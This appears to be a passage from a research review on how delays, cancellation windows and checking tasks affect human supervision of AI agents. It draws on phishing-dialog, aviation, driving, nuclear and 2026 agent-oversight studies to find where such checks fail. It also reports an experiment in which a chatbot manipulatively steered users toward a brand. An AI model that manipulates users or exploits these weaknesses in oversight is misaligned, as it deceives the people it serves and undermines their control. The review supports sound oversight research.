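These findings make the waiting experiments hard to interpret. During the 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants may have formed their own answer and then compared it with the AI's, which is why the experimenters expected the wait to help. But the message about processing the image could also have made the AI seem slow and therefore poor, as in Efendić and colleagues' studies. It could equally have made the AI seem careful, which would have reduced any benefit from thinking. A fall in overreliance alone is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

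If a delay works by making people think for themselves, they should become better at telling good advice from bad, whereas a change in the machine's reputation should affect reliance on both. Park's results fit the first explanation best, because slowness increased reliance on good algorithms and reduced it on bad ones. The pooled results from the meal task partly fit it, because forcing changed people's answers much more when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. However, those results include two designs with no imposed wait.

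Srinivasan and Thomason's forced ten-second pause came after the suggestion was on the screen, so users were unlikely to see it as extra work by the machine. The pause is therefore more likely to have worked because users thought for themselves (or were asked to think) than because their impression of the AI changed. The failure of the "thinking" message is weaker evidence for this, because it was used on sceptical users and for a different kind of mistake. None of these experiments ran the cleaner test, which would give the same people the same delay before or after the advice, with and without a message about what the machine was doing.

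If this reading is right, it favours cancellation windows over slow agents. During a cancellation window, the reviewer can check a specific proposed action. An agent that takes longer to produce a proposal gives the reviewer nothing to check in the meantime, and may look more careful than it is.

Records of how long reviewers take cannot replace an experiment. In a study described in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the belief by moving a slider. Those who took longer after the recommendation were more likely to revise, and they moved further towards the AI. The paper warns against a causal reading, since deciding how far to move the slider itself takes time. Longer approval times are therefore not good evidence that a firm's reviewers are being more sceptical.

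### Hurrying people

Researchers can also test the value of time by putting people under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while others had to answer first. Two on-screen timers created the time pressure, one for the whole session and one for the current puzzle.

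In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without time pressure. Under pressure, those who saw the AI's recommendation first overrelied on it more than people given other kinds of help, and they answered faster. These differences did not appear without time pressure. Time pressure seems to do the most harm when people can save time by agreeing, as reviewers with an "approve" button and a long queue usually can.

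In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. People changed their behaviour when they first came under time pressure, and they kept behaving in much the same way after the timers were removed. Reviewers who learn to approve quickly during a busy hour may likewise keep doing so when the queue is short.

This supports giving reviewers enough time, which is different from forcing them to wait. Reviewers without a deadline can decide which cases deserve more thought, while a forced pause is equally long for obvious and difficult cases. More time is not always enough. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues, in which people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them.

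### Forcing that failed

Cognitive forcing does not always work, even when it requires more than waiting. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, which matches the uneven benefit in the meal task. Psychiatric risk is closer than the meal task to the decisions for which firms and hospitals would want a safeguard, so this failure deserves at least as much weight as Buçinca and colleagues' success. It counts against forcing in general more than against delays, since many forcing designs contain no fixed wait.

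Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment suggests that giving people information may help more than forcing them to make an effort. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example towards a particular brand. Without protection, they followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7 per cent when a separate program warned them as the manipulation happened.

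Other participants had to write a response to each warning before they could continue. They followed 63.0 per cent of the warnings, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With roughly 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot show that writing a response did harm, but it gives no sign that writing helped. This is a reason to tell reviewers what looks suspicious about an action during a cancellation window, as well as giving them time to look at it.

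### From advice to actions

Reviewing an agent's actions is harder than the task most of these participants had. They judged one self-contained answer at a time, usually with everything they needed on the screen. Someone reviewing a proposed deletion may have to open the customer's record or trace the proposal back to a mistake the agent made 20 steps earlier, which takes longer than ten seconds. Experiments with delayed links and warning dialogs more closely resemble approving an action, because participants have to decide whether to click.

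The systems in these experiments also differed from current agents. Buçinca and colleagues and Srinivasan and Thomason used simulated AIs for their delay experiments, and Efendić and colleagues described a statistical algorithm. Tan and colleagues used a real language model, but it only produced text and was well behind the best systems by late 2026. A wrong approval could not delete a file or send a payment in any of these experiments. Participants had only a few pence or cents at stake per answer, and higher stakes might make people use a delay better.

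Errors were also far more common than they would be with a good agent. Suppose the 30-second wait in the meal task really did reduce overreliance by the pooled 16 percentage points. With one suggestion in four wrong, people would wait 12.5 minutes for each error they avoided. If one suggestion in 100 were wrong and the effect stayed the same, they would wait more than five hours. The effect would probably shrink, since people who rarely see an error have little reason to spend the wait looking for one. Five hours of waiting might be worthwhile to prevent the deletion of a production database, but not to prevent a badly worded e-mail.

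## Experiments on delaying a click or an approval

Security dialogs are the closest laboratory match to approving an agent's action. Computer users see many harmless requests to install a program, grant a permission or open a link, and occasionally a harmful one that looks much the same. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, compare this with the boy who cried wolf, because people who have dismissed hundreds of needless alerts stop reading them. Someone who approves an agent's deletions all afternoon has the same problem.

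Most of the delays in these experiments are forced pauses on a link or an "install" button. They delay an action, unlike pauses after AI advice, so researchers can count how many harmful actions go through.

### A delay inside a bundle

TORPEDO, an add-on for email programs, is designed to protect against phishing emails, which imitate a trusted organisation to lure the reader to a fake website. When the user moves the mouse over a link, a small box shows the real web address, with the domain (the part that identifies the site, such as example.com) in bold. TORPEDO disables the link for about three seconds so that the user has time to look at the address.

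Berens, Schaub and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together*, cite a 2016 test in which people with TORPEDO judged 85 per cent of phishing emails correctly, compared with 43 per cent for people who saw the address only in the bar at the bottom of the window. The delay did not cause this difference, because the TORPEDO group judged screenshots in which the address was always visible and never had to wait for a link to start working. They did have the box, the bold domain and a diagram that explained how to spot a fake address. They also decided faster than the other group.

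Berens and colleagues then tested a working version in an experiment with 409 people. The tool blocked links to unfamiliar sites for three seconds, but not links to popular sites. People with the tool were better at telling phishing emails from real ones than people without it, and better than people who had only watched a five-minute training video. Those who had both did best. But everyone who had to wait also had the box and the bold domain, so this experiment could not isolate the effect of the delay either.

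### The delay on its own

*Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, separated the effect of a delay from that of a warning in an experiment with 1,320 people. Participants checked whether the links in 15 emails worked, without knowing that the study was about phishing. Three of the emails contained a phishing link. In ten of the eleven groups, moving the mouse over a phishing link brought up a warning with the link's real address and disabled the link for 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds.

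For half of those ten groups, the link in the email never worked. These participants had to click the real address inside the warning to continue, a design that Petelka and colleagues call *focused attention*. The eleventh group saw no warning.

| What participants saw | Share of phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| No warning | 87.5% |
| Warning only | about 59% |
| Warning with a delay of 2 to 5 seconds | about 47% |
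| Warning with focused attention | about 42% |
| Warning with both | 37.5% |

Compared with a plain warning, a delay alone prevented about 12 clicks in every 100, and focused attention alone prevented about 17. Adding a delay to focused attention prevented only about five more. These figures are calculated from averages that Petelka and colleagues report for overlapping sets of groups.

Petelka and colleagues conclude from pooled averages and a regression that focused attention alone reduced clicks more than delay alone. When they compared individual groups of about 120 people, focused attention alone did not differ significantly from any of the delays alone, and neither focused attention alone nor any delay alone differed significantly from the plain warning. Both measures therefore fairly clearly reduced clicks, but it is less clear which reduced them more.

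Click rates did not differ significantly between delays of two, three, four and five seconds, although one regression gave five seconds a slight advantage. Among people who had only a delay, those who waited three seconds clicked most, and those who waited four or five clicked about equally often. The five-second groups, with and without focused attention, averaged 40.8 per cent, compared with 42.2 per cent for all the delayed groups together. If more time steadily helped people recognise a fake address, as the simple catch-rate formula assumes, click rates should have fallen more clearly with longer delays. Perhaps most people who were going to recognise the address did so within two seconds, or perhaps the interruption mattered more than its length.

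Some people may have given up waiting for a link to start working. Participants with a delay kept the mouse on a phishing link for 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 seconds for those without. Most of the delays were longer than 2.1 seconds, so many people probably moved on before the link worked.

Both measures also deterred some people from clicking harmless links. Each participant saw one harmless link with a false warning. Participants clicked it 41 per cent of the time when the warning used a delay and 33 per cent when it used focused attention, compared with roughly three quarters of the time for similarly prominent links without a warning. These averages again overlap because some groups had both measures. Focused attention reduced clicks on the harmless link as well as the phishing links, so at least part of its advantage over the delay came from general caution rather than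 better judgment.

Participants did not find either measure especially intrusive. The typical rating was between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between designs or lengths of delay. In written comments, however, people called the delay intrusive or wanted it removed more often than any other feature, and nobody complained about focused attention. Two participants thought the program was checking the link during the delay, and that the link must be safe once they could click it. A forced pause before approving an agent's action could create the same false impression, unless the screen makes clear that the reviewer must do the checking.

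The click rates are probably too high. After the experiment, 59 per cent of participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in a research study. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since people in every group had the same reason to feel safe.

### Locking the risky button

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues studied dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky choice. In their first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows request to install software. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In one version of the dialog, a yellow highlight moved towards the publisher's name and the install button stayed disabled for five seconds. In another, participants had to retype the name before installing.

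With an ordinary dialog, people installed the fake company's software 61 per cent of the time and Microsoft's 63 per cent. With the highlight and the delay, those figures were 31 and 60 per cent. This is better evidence than a general fall in clicks, because people accepted the bad request far less often but the good one almost as often as before.

The highlight alone accounted for part of the drop in acceptance. When people saw it with the install button enabled immediately, they accepted the fake publisher 43 per cent of the time. With the five-second delay added, the rate was 31 per cent. That 12-point difference is the best estimate of the delay's effect, but with about 95 people in each group, it could easily be chance.

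Retyping the name led to almost the same rate of bad installations as the delay, at 32 per cent, but fewer people installed the software without noticing the name. Only 8 per cent of those who retyped it both installed the fake company's software and failed to pick out its name afterwards, compared with 15 per cent with the highlight and delay and 51 per cent with the ordinary dialog. Most people who went ahead after retyping had noticed the odd name and installed the software anyway. Some participants in pilot tests said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Neither a delay nor a retyping step will stop a reviewer who reads a request correctly but misjudges the danger.

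In the second experiment, a game requested permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested a ten-second version of the delay to see whether more time would help.

| Dialog | Granted access to all files | Granted the harmless permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 19% | 24% |

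The longer delay seems to have reduced approvals of both requests about equally. Each delayed group had only about 35 people, so these percentages are rough, and neither delay was significantly better than the ordinary dialog at helping people distinguish the dangerous request from the harmless one. Measuring only the dangerous permissions would have made the ten-second delay look like a success, but people also refused three quarters of the harmless requests, which an agent's owner would notice.

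### What survives repetition

People in these experiments saw an unfamiliar dialog once or a few times. Petelka and colleagues' participants even clicked less as they saw more warnings, probably because the first three warnings were all correct. Someone reviewing an agent's actions is more likely to see the same approval screen many times when nothing is wrong. This usually leads to *habituation*, a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence.

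In a third experiment, with 872 people, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues deliberately created habituation. Participants had five minutes to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could, and only the "yes" button worked. A line of text reported how many dialogs they had answered. Halfway through, the text changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. With the ordinary dialog, 14 per cent of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 59 per cent when the dialog used the moving highlight and a delay, and 73 per cent when people had to retype the line.

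Bright colours without a delay did little better than the ordinary dialog, at 15 per cent, although they had worked well on people seeing them for the first time. The delay therefore kept much more of its effect than the colours did after about 20 repetitions. However, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues again tested the delay only together with the highlight. They also note that people annoyed by the slower dialogs had more reason to look for a way to get out of them.

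Everyone in that experiment was already habituated, so it could not show how much attention each design had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) measured this by changing the text after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds of answering them. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third of its original level as habituation increased. Designs that delayed people still did better than the ordinary one, but attention declined with some of them too. Attention held up in the two designs that made people act on the text, either by retyping it or by moving the mouse across it.

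The mouse sweep took less time than retyping. In the 2013 experiment, people took 37 seconds to work it out the first time and less than five seconds once they had practised. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of the 2014 study and found that retyping did not get faster with practice. Both designs force people to attend to a particular piece of text, so they are useful only if the designer knows which text matters.

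Busse and colleagues also tested whether people pay more attention when they have something to lose. In an online study with 1,236 people, some participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a harmless warning, and lost all the bonus money they had accumulated if they clicked through a real one. They made fewer wrong choices than participants with no money at stake, and larger bonuses reduced wrong choices further. Losing the bonus for the first time made people slightly more careful, but only briefly. Reviewers who would be held responsible for a deleted database may therefore read more carefully than most of these participants, but a single bad experience is unlikely to keep them careful for long.

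Habits can also carry over from one dialog to another. Busse and colleagues cite a field study by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people were more likely to agree to a request that looked like a typical licence agreement. If an agent's approval screen looks like every other box with an "OK" button, people could approve requests out of the same habit from the first day. Busse and colleagues also cite brain-imaging research by Anderson, Vance and others, who found that varying a warning's appearance reduced habituation, including over a week. Varying an approval screen's appearance would take little work and add no waiting.

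### Waiting compared with checking

Retyping takes time, so its success could come from the delay or from the checking. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) compared slow tasks that required people to check something with slow tasks that did not. The 2,673 participants, in the United States, Germany and Japan, played office workers dealing with a mailbox. In the main American experiment, each participant had 14 emails, three of them phishing.

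One group used an ordinary mailbox, where clicking a link took them straight to the site. A second group first saw a page with the address and had to confirm. A third group had to drag the pieces of the address back into place, a task that nobody could fail. The remaining participants had to identify the domain by choosing it from a list, highlighting it or typing it. If their answer did not match the real domain, they were shown the difference and could still choose to continue.

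Participants visited 74.5 per cent of the phishing sites from the ordinary mailbox, 57 per cent with the confirmation page and 61 per cent with the dragging task. The three checking tasks together reduced this to 35 per cent. Dragging and highlighting both took a typical participant six or seven seconds, but participants visited 54 to 71 per cent of the sites with the dragging task and 35 to 47 per cent with the highlighting task, depending on the kind of fake address. The dragging task was also no better than the confirmation page, which took three seconds. Time and activity alone therefore reduced visits much less than a task that people could get wrong.

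The largest gain was against typo-squatted addresses, which differ from a real one by a character or two, such as "paypai" for "paypal". People fell for 79 per cent of these in the ordinary mailbox, 47 per cent when they only highlighted the domain, and 17 per cent when they had to type it. Someone who means to visit PayPal will usually type the correct name, and the program can then warn them that the link goes elsewhere. Highlighting probably helped less because it is easy to select a misspelt word without noticing the mistake.

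Typing the domain worked less well when the fake one began with the company's name, as in "example-login.com". People visited 43 per cent of those sites, compared with 77 per cent from the ordinary mailbox. A person who does not know the company's real domain may copy the fake one and pass the check.

The checking tasks added 7 to 10 seconds per link on average. Participants also followed fewer genuine links, 82 per cent compared with 91 per cent in the ordinary mailbox, although Lain and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant. In a longer follow-up with 25 emails, the tasks still reduced visits to phishing sites from 83 to 49 per cent. They added the same time per link and reduced genuine visits by a similar amount.

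False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. People typed the wrong answer for 19 per cent of legitimate links, often because they entered the whole address instead of the domain, and for 31 per cent of phishing links. If one link in 1,000 were phishing and these rates held, people would see about 630 false mismatch messages for every correct one. Participants already ignored nearly nine in ten of the false messages and would probably learn to ignore the rest. Lain and colleagues therefore recommend using such tasks sparingly.

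How well the tasks work also depends on the reader's skills. In Germany, they cut the share of phishing sites that participants visited from 53 to 26 per cent. In Japan, participants visited 57 per cent with the tasks and 61 per cent with the simple confirmation page. Lain and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with the Latin alphabet was one reason for the smaller effect, though the Japanese participants were also older and may have understood the instructions differently. A manager who cannot read database commands might similarly gain little from retyping one.

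### From dialogs to agents' requests

Checking probably also works better than waiting when people approve an agent's actions, but the particular checks used in these experiments may not work there. In each experiment, the danger was revealed by a short piece of text that the researchers had identified in advance. An agent may ask to run a long script or change several files at once, and the mistake could be in any line or in something the request leaves out. For example, retyping the name of the customer table would not tell a manager that a blank "last order" field can belong to a live customer.

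A better check for agents might ask what the person intended, as the typing task did. Before approving a deletion, the manager could enter the number of accounts she expects to be deleted. If she enters 600 and the agent has queued 3,600, the harness can show the mismatch. That would give her a reason to investigate, whereas a ten-second pause would leave her looking at the same list. None of these researchers tested such a check on an agent. It would miss the error if the list contained 600 accounts but they were the wrong ones. It also requires her to have her own expectation, which is less likely the more of the work she has delegated.

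The results apply less well to cancellation windows than to approval gates. In the dialog experiments, a person who lost patience or looked away did not install the software or open the link, so giving up counted as a success. With a cancellation window, that part of the benefit would disappear, because a reviewer who gave up would let the harmful action through.

The pauses also lasted ten seconds or less, and even the habituation experiments took only minutes. As in the experiments on AI advice, harmful cases were far more common than they would be with a good agent. Trials with actual agents are needed to find out whether people who supervise them for months keep reading the requests. The dialog experiments give no good reason to expect that a fixed wait would keep people reading, and they suggest that a wait much beyond five seconds mainly makes people refuse more requests, harmful or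 not.

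## Studies of people supervising automation

Pilots and plant operators have supervised automated systems for decades, often for hours at a time with nothing going wrong. Supervising a good AI agent is more like their work than like a few minutes of laboratory dialogs, because faults are rare and the supervisor has other things to do. Their work is a less exact guide to the drawbacks of waiting, because an aircraft or a reactor keeps changing while its operators think, whereas software can usually hold a deletion for an hour without harm.

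### A mode error, step by step

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, killing more than 80 people. The most likely explanation is that the pilots set the descent in the wrong mode. One knob set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, and a push-button switched between the two modes. Both settings appeared on the same display, and the mode indicators looked alike. To descend at 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, a pilot would dial in 3.3. In vertical-speed mode, 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute, which is about how fast the aircraft came down.

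This kind of event is an *automation surprise*, in which an automated system does something its operator didn't expect. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) applied the term to flight crews, and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explained how such surprises develop. The crew first expects the automation to do something different from what its settings will make it do, here because it is in the wrong mode. The autopilot then begins the descent as commanded. The instruments show the true mode and rate of descent, but the pilots have no reason to suspect a mistake.

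Woods and Sarter found that when automation does something the crew does not expect, the crew generally notices from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and not from displays of the automation's state. By then, there may be too little time left to recover.

Extra time would have helped much more at some of these steps than at others. A five-second delay between dialling in the number and starting the descent would probably have achieved little, because the pilots believed the number was right. Capping the descent rate near the intended one would have helped more, because it would have given the pilots about four times as long to notice the problem. At 3,300 feet a minute, an aircraft loses 1,000 feet in 18 seconds, compared with 75 seconds at the intended rate. Any extra time after they noticed the problem would also have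 been useful.

Other crews have made the same mistake. A list of accidents and near misses compiled by MITRE, an American research organisation, includes an A320 that almost landed three miles short of Gatwick in 1988 because it was in vertical speed mode. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter deliberately triggered this mode during a simulated approach, which caused a rapid descent below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect it until the aircraft had strayed significantly from the path. With so few pilots, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

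Woods and Sarter drew on simulator studies, incident reports, surveys and conversations with pilots. They found that surprises are most likely when three conditions hold together: the automation acts without having just been told to, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. All three often hold for AI agents. The data manager in the earlier example gives one instruction, does not know how the agent identifies closed accounts, and sees only a list of record numbers. A one-minute cancellation window could easily expire without her suspecting anything. It would help her more to see how many of the listed accounts had paid an invoice that month.

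### The ironies of automation

Designers tend to automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators then lose their skills while the machine does the routine work, yet have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

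Bainbridge, writing about process plants and flight decks, drew on other people's studies, including experiments on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events. She concluded from these experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

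Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of *automation complacency*, in which people check an automated system too little to catch its failures. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People using an AI agent are normally in this situation, since they delegate work so that they can do something else.

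Bainbridge also gives a good argument for slowing machines down. If a computer considers more factors than a person could, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the operator has to check the details, the computer must work at a speed and by methods the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A rate limit slows an agent down but doesn't make its methods easier to follow. If an agent deletes one record a minute, its supervisor has time to check each deletion, but also needs to see why the agent chose that record.

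Close checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when its operators had a computer to help them, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Research on automated driving has produced hundreds of measurements of how quickly people can take over from the automation. In some automated cars, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The driver then has a *time budget*, which is the time left before the car reaches a situation the automation cannot handle.

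*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to intervene after a request or a critical event on the road. Averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how various conditions changed the average in comparisons within the same study.

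| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

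The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Still, the large effect of sound is a reason not to rely on silent notifications to alert reviewers when a cancellation window opens.

Drivers who are given more time to take over control respond more slowly, because they first check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. The catch-rate formula for cancellation windows assumes that recognition time does not depend on the window's length. If reviewers slow down as drivers do, lengthening a window will catch fewer additional errors than the formula predicts.

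The averages are also a poor guide to the cases that cause crashes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they exclude drivers who never responded. A fast response can be dangerous too, since several studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered too hard. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency than on a real road. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to propose general guidelines on how much time is safe.

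### Reacting before understanding

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, possibly because this is largely a reflex. The time before drivers consciously steer or brake varies much more.

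Researchers recommend giving drivers more time to take over from automation than they need to react. In the studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given seven seconds still had low *situation awareness*, or grasp of what is around them and what is about to happen. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended budgets exceed the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by six seconds, so more than two thirds of the recommended time comes after a typical driver has started to act.

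Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse, because drivers who receive a request to take over too early may ignore it as a false alarm. This is a hypothesis for future experiments, and there is little evidence that outcomes get worse with longer budgets. In eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. One study that tested budgets of up to a minute found ten seconds acceptable, while older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

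Understanding a chemical plant takes much longer than understanding a road. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to act sooner can use only minimal information. Someone who takes over a half-finished database migration from an AI agent similarly has to reconstruct what the agent has done and why. They can press "stop" within ten seconds, but that may be far too little time to judge whether they should.

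Bainbridge's advice for emergencies depends on how long the process can safely run without intervention. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown is acceptable. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

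Many agent tasks belong in the first group. Pausing a list of deletions does little harm, so the harness can pause them without waiting for a person to diagnose the problem. Stopping a database migration halfway could itself do harm, so an agent doing that kind of work needs a safe stopping point planned in advance.

### The 30-minute rule

The nuclear industry designs plants so that operators do not have to act in the first minutes of an emergency. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop quickly, "typically less than 30 minutes". No human intervention should then be necessary for approximately 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for control-room actions, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere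 in the plant.

The British period starts when operators receive a signal that a safety system is needed. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that caused the problem, so time spent detecting the fault uses up part of the 30 minutes.

Suppose engineers estimate that operators need 12 minutes to detect and diagnose a fault and plan a response, and another five to carry it out. In the plant's safety case, the formal argument that it is safe, the engineers still cannot assume that operators start their response before 30 minutes have passed. The plant therefore has to stay safe without the operators' help for at least 35 minutes, or at least 45 if detection, diagnosis and planning take 40.

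ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is a design principle based on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms before they understand the situation. Under the rule, designers must also provide enough automatic protection, such as enough cooling water to last through the early part of an accident. The rule is therefore evidence of what a cautious industry considers prudent, but it does not show how many errors the 30 minutes prevent.

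Operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed, without waiting half an hour. The design should stop them from switching off a system that is responding correctly.

The rule also has exceptions. Operators of simpler facilities can argue that they do not need the full period, and inspectors judge older plants case by case. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might reasonably respond to an alarm in less than 30 minutes because the driver is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

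Automatic systems protect the plant while its operators think, but an AI agent's action goes ahead when the cancellation window expires, however long the window is. A closer equivalent is a circuit breaker that stops the agent and holds its pending actions until someone has understood the problem. The crane driver's short response time is a better model for an emergency stop button, provided that stopping the agent is safe. In either case, someone or something has to raise the alarm first. ONR also warns that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one. Training, procedures and the design of the display also matter.

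### Five seconds before a strike

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy organisation, proposes a much shorter minimum delay for AI-enabled weapons, at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement that follows. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define them, so an operator could comply by approving a recommendation after only scanning it.

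The minimum would apply to lethal decisions about people and about platforms such as ships. It would not apply to defences against incoming rockets and shells, which have to fire within seconds or milliseconds. Commanders could also waive the minimum when operations required it.

ARI bases the five-second figure partly on the driving studies, which it interprets as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness and that the gains diminish after seven. For an upper limit, it cites research on telling friend from foe in combat, in which identification was significantly less effective when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

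The driving research gives little support for choosing five seconds. The average of 2.72 seconds measures how long drivers take to begin acting, and only one of the eleven studies listed by Liang and colleagues recommended a time budget as short as five seconds. Gold and colleagues found low awareness at seven seconds, which also suggests that five is too short for a considered judgment. The combat research does not set an upper limit on thinking time, because it concerns out-of-date positions. An operator whose display keeps updating could think for longer without relying on old information.

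A weapons operator may also have to judge things that are not on the screen. In ARI's opening scenario, a naval officer sees a target with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She does not have time to ask whether the radio signals that the system matched to the vessel really come from it. Five seconds might be enough for her to think of the question, but rarely to answer it. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' software installation experiment, by contrast, the warning sign was a misspelt name on the screen.

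ARI proposes a five-second minimum, but its main historical example involves a longer period. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, which ARI describes as too short for a trained operator to override the system's recommendation. ARI accepts that the case does not prove that a five-second minimum would have prevented the shooting, and presents the minimum as something that makes a solution possible.

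ARI acknowledges the military objection that an opponent without a delay could act faster. The exclusions and waivers partly address this, but they also mean that the rule would apply mainly when there is time to spare. In those cases, waiting a minute instead of five seconds might allow a much better check with little added disadvantage. ARI replies that five seconds is only a minimum, and that commanders could require longer where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous, but the proposal does not oblige them to do so.

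A minimum wait for each recommendation also does not limit how many an operator handles at once. If ten arrive together and their waits run at the same time, the operator has half a second for each. A cap on open recommendations per operator would prevent this.

The proposed five-second delay would give an operator who already suspects a mistake time to stop the engagement, since drivers typically react to an alert in about three seconds. An operator who suspects nothing would gain little unless the display also showed what was uncertain about the target. Requiring approval before engagement would protect better than a delay that ends in automatic engagement.

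## Trials of people and monitors supervising AI agents

In several trials from 2026, a person or a monitor supervises an AI agent. The trials vary when the supervisor checks the agent's work, what the supervisor sees or which model does the checking, and the agent usually waits until the check is over. Hardly any vary the length of a delay, so they are better evidence on what a supervisor needs during a cancellation window than on how long the window should be.

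### When checking early saves time

A pause can save time if it stops an agent from building on a mistake. Suppose an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at the second step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent works for 160 seconds and then has to redo seven steps, for a total of 300 seconds. If the user also checks after the fourth step, the agent redoes only three steps and finishes after 220 seconds. If the mistake comes at the eighth step, the agent needs 180 seconds with or without the extra check.

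*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing when an agent should ask the user to check its work. For each possible schedule of checks, the model adds up the expected time spent checking, searching back to the first wrong step, and redoing the work from there. It then picks the schedule with the lowest total. The risk of an error grows quickly with the number of unchecked steps, because an agent that gets each step right with probability p gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 91 per cent per step, it completes 12 steps without an error only 32 per cent of the time.

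In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once checking on the model's schedule and once checking only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check also took 38 per cent less time on average, since people had only the latest steps to review.

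Scheduled checks cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early and by 2 per cent when it went wrong midway, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the agent went wrong late.

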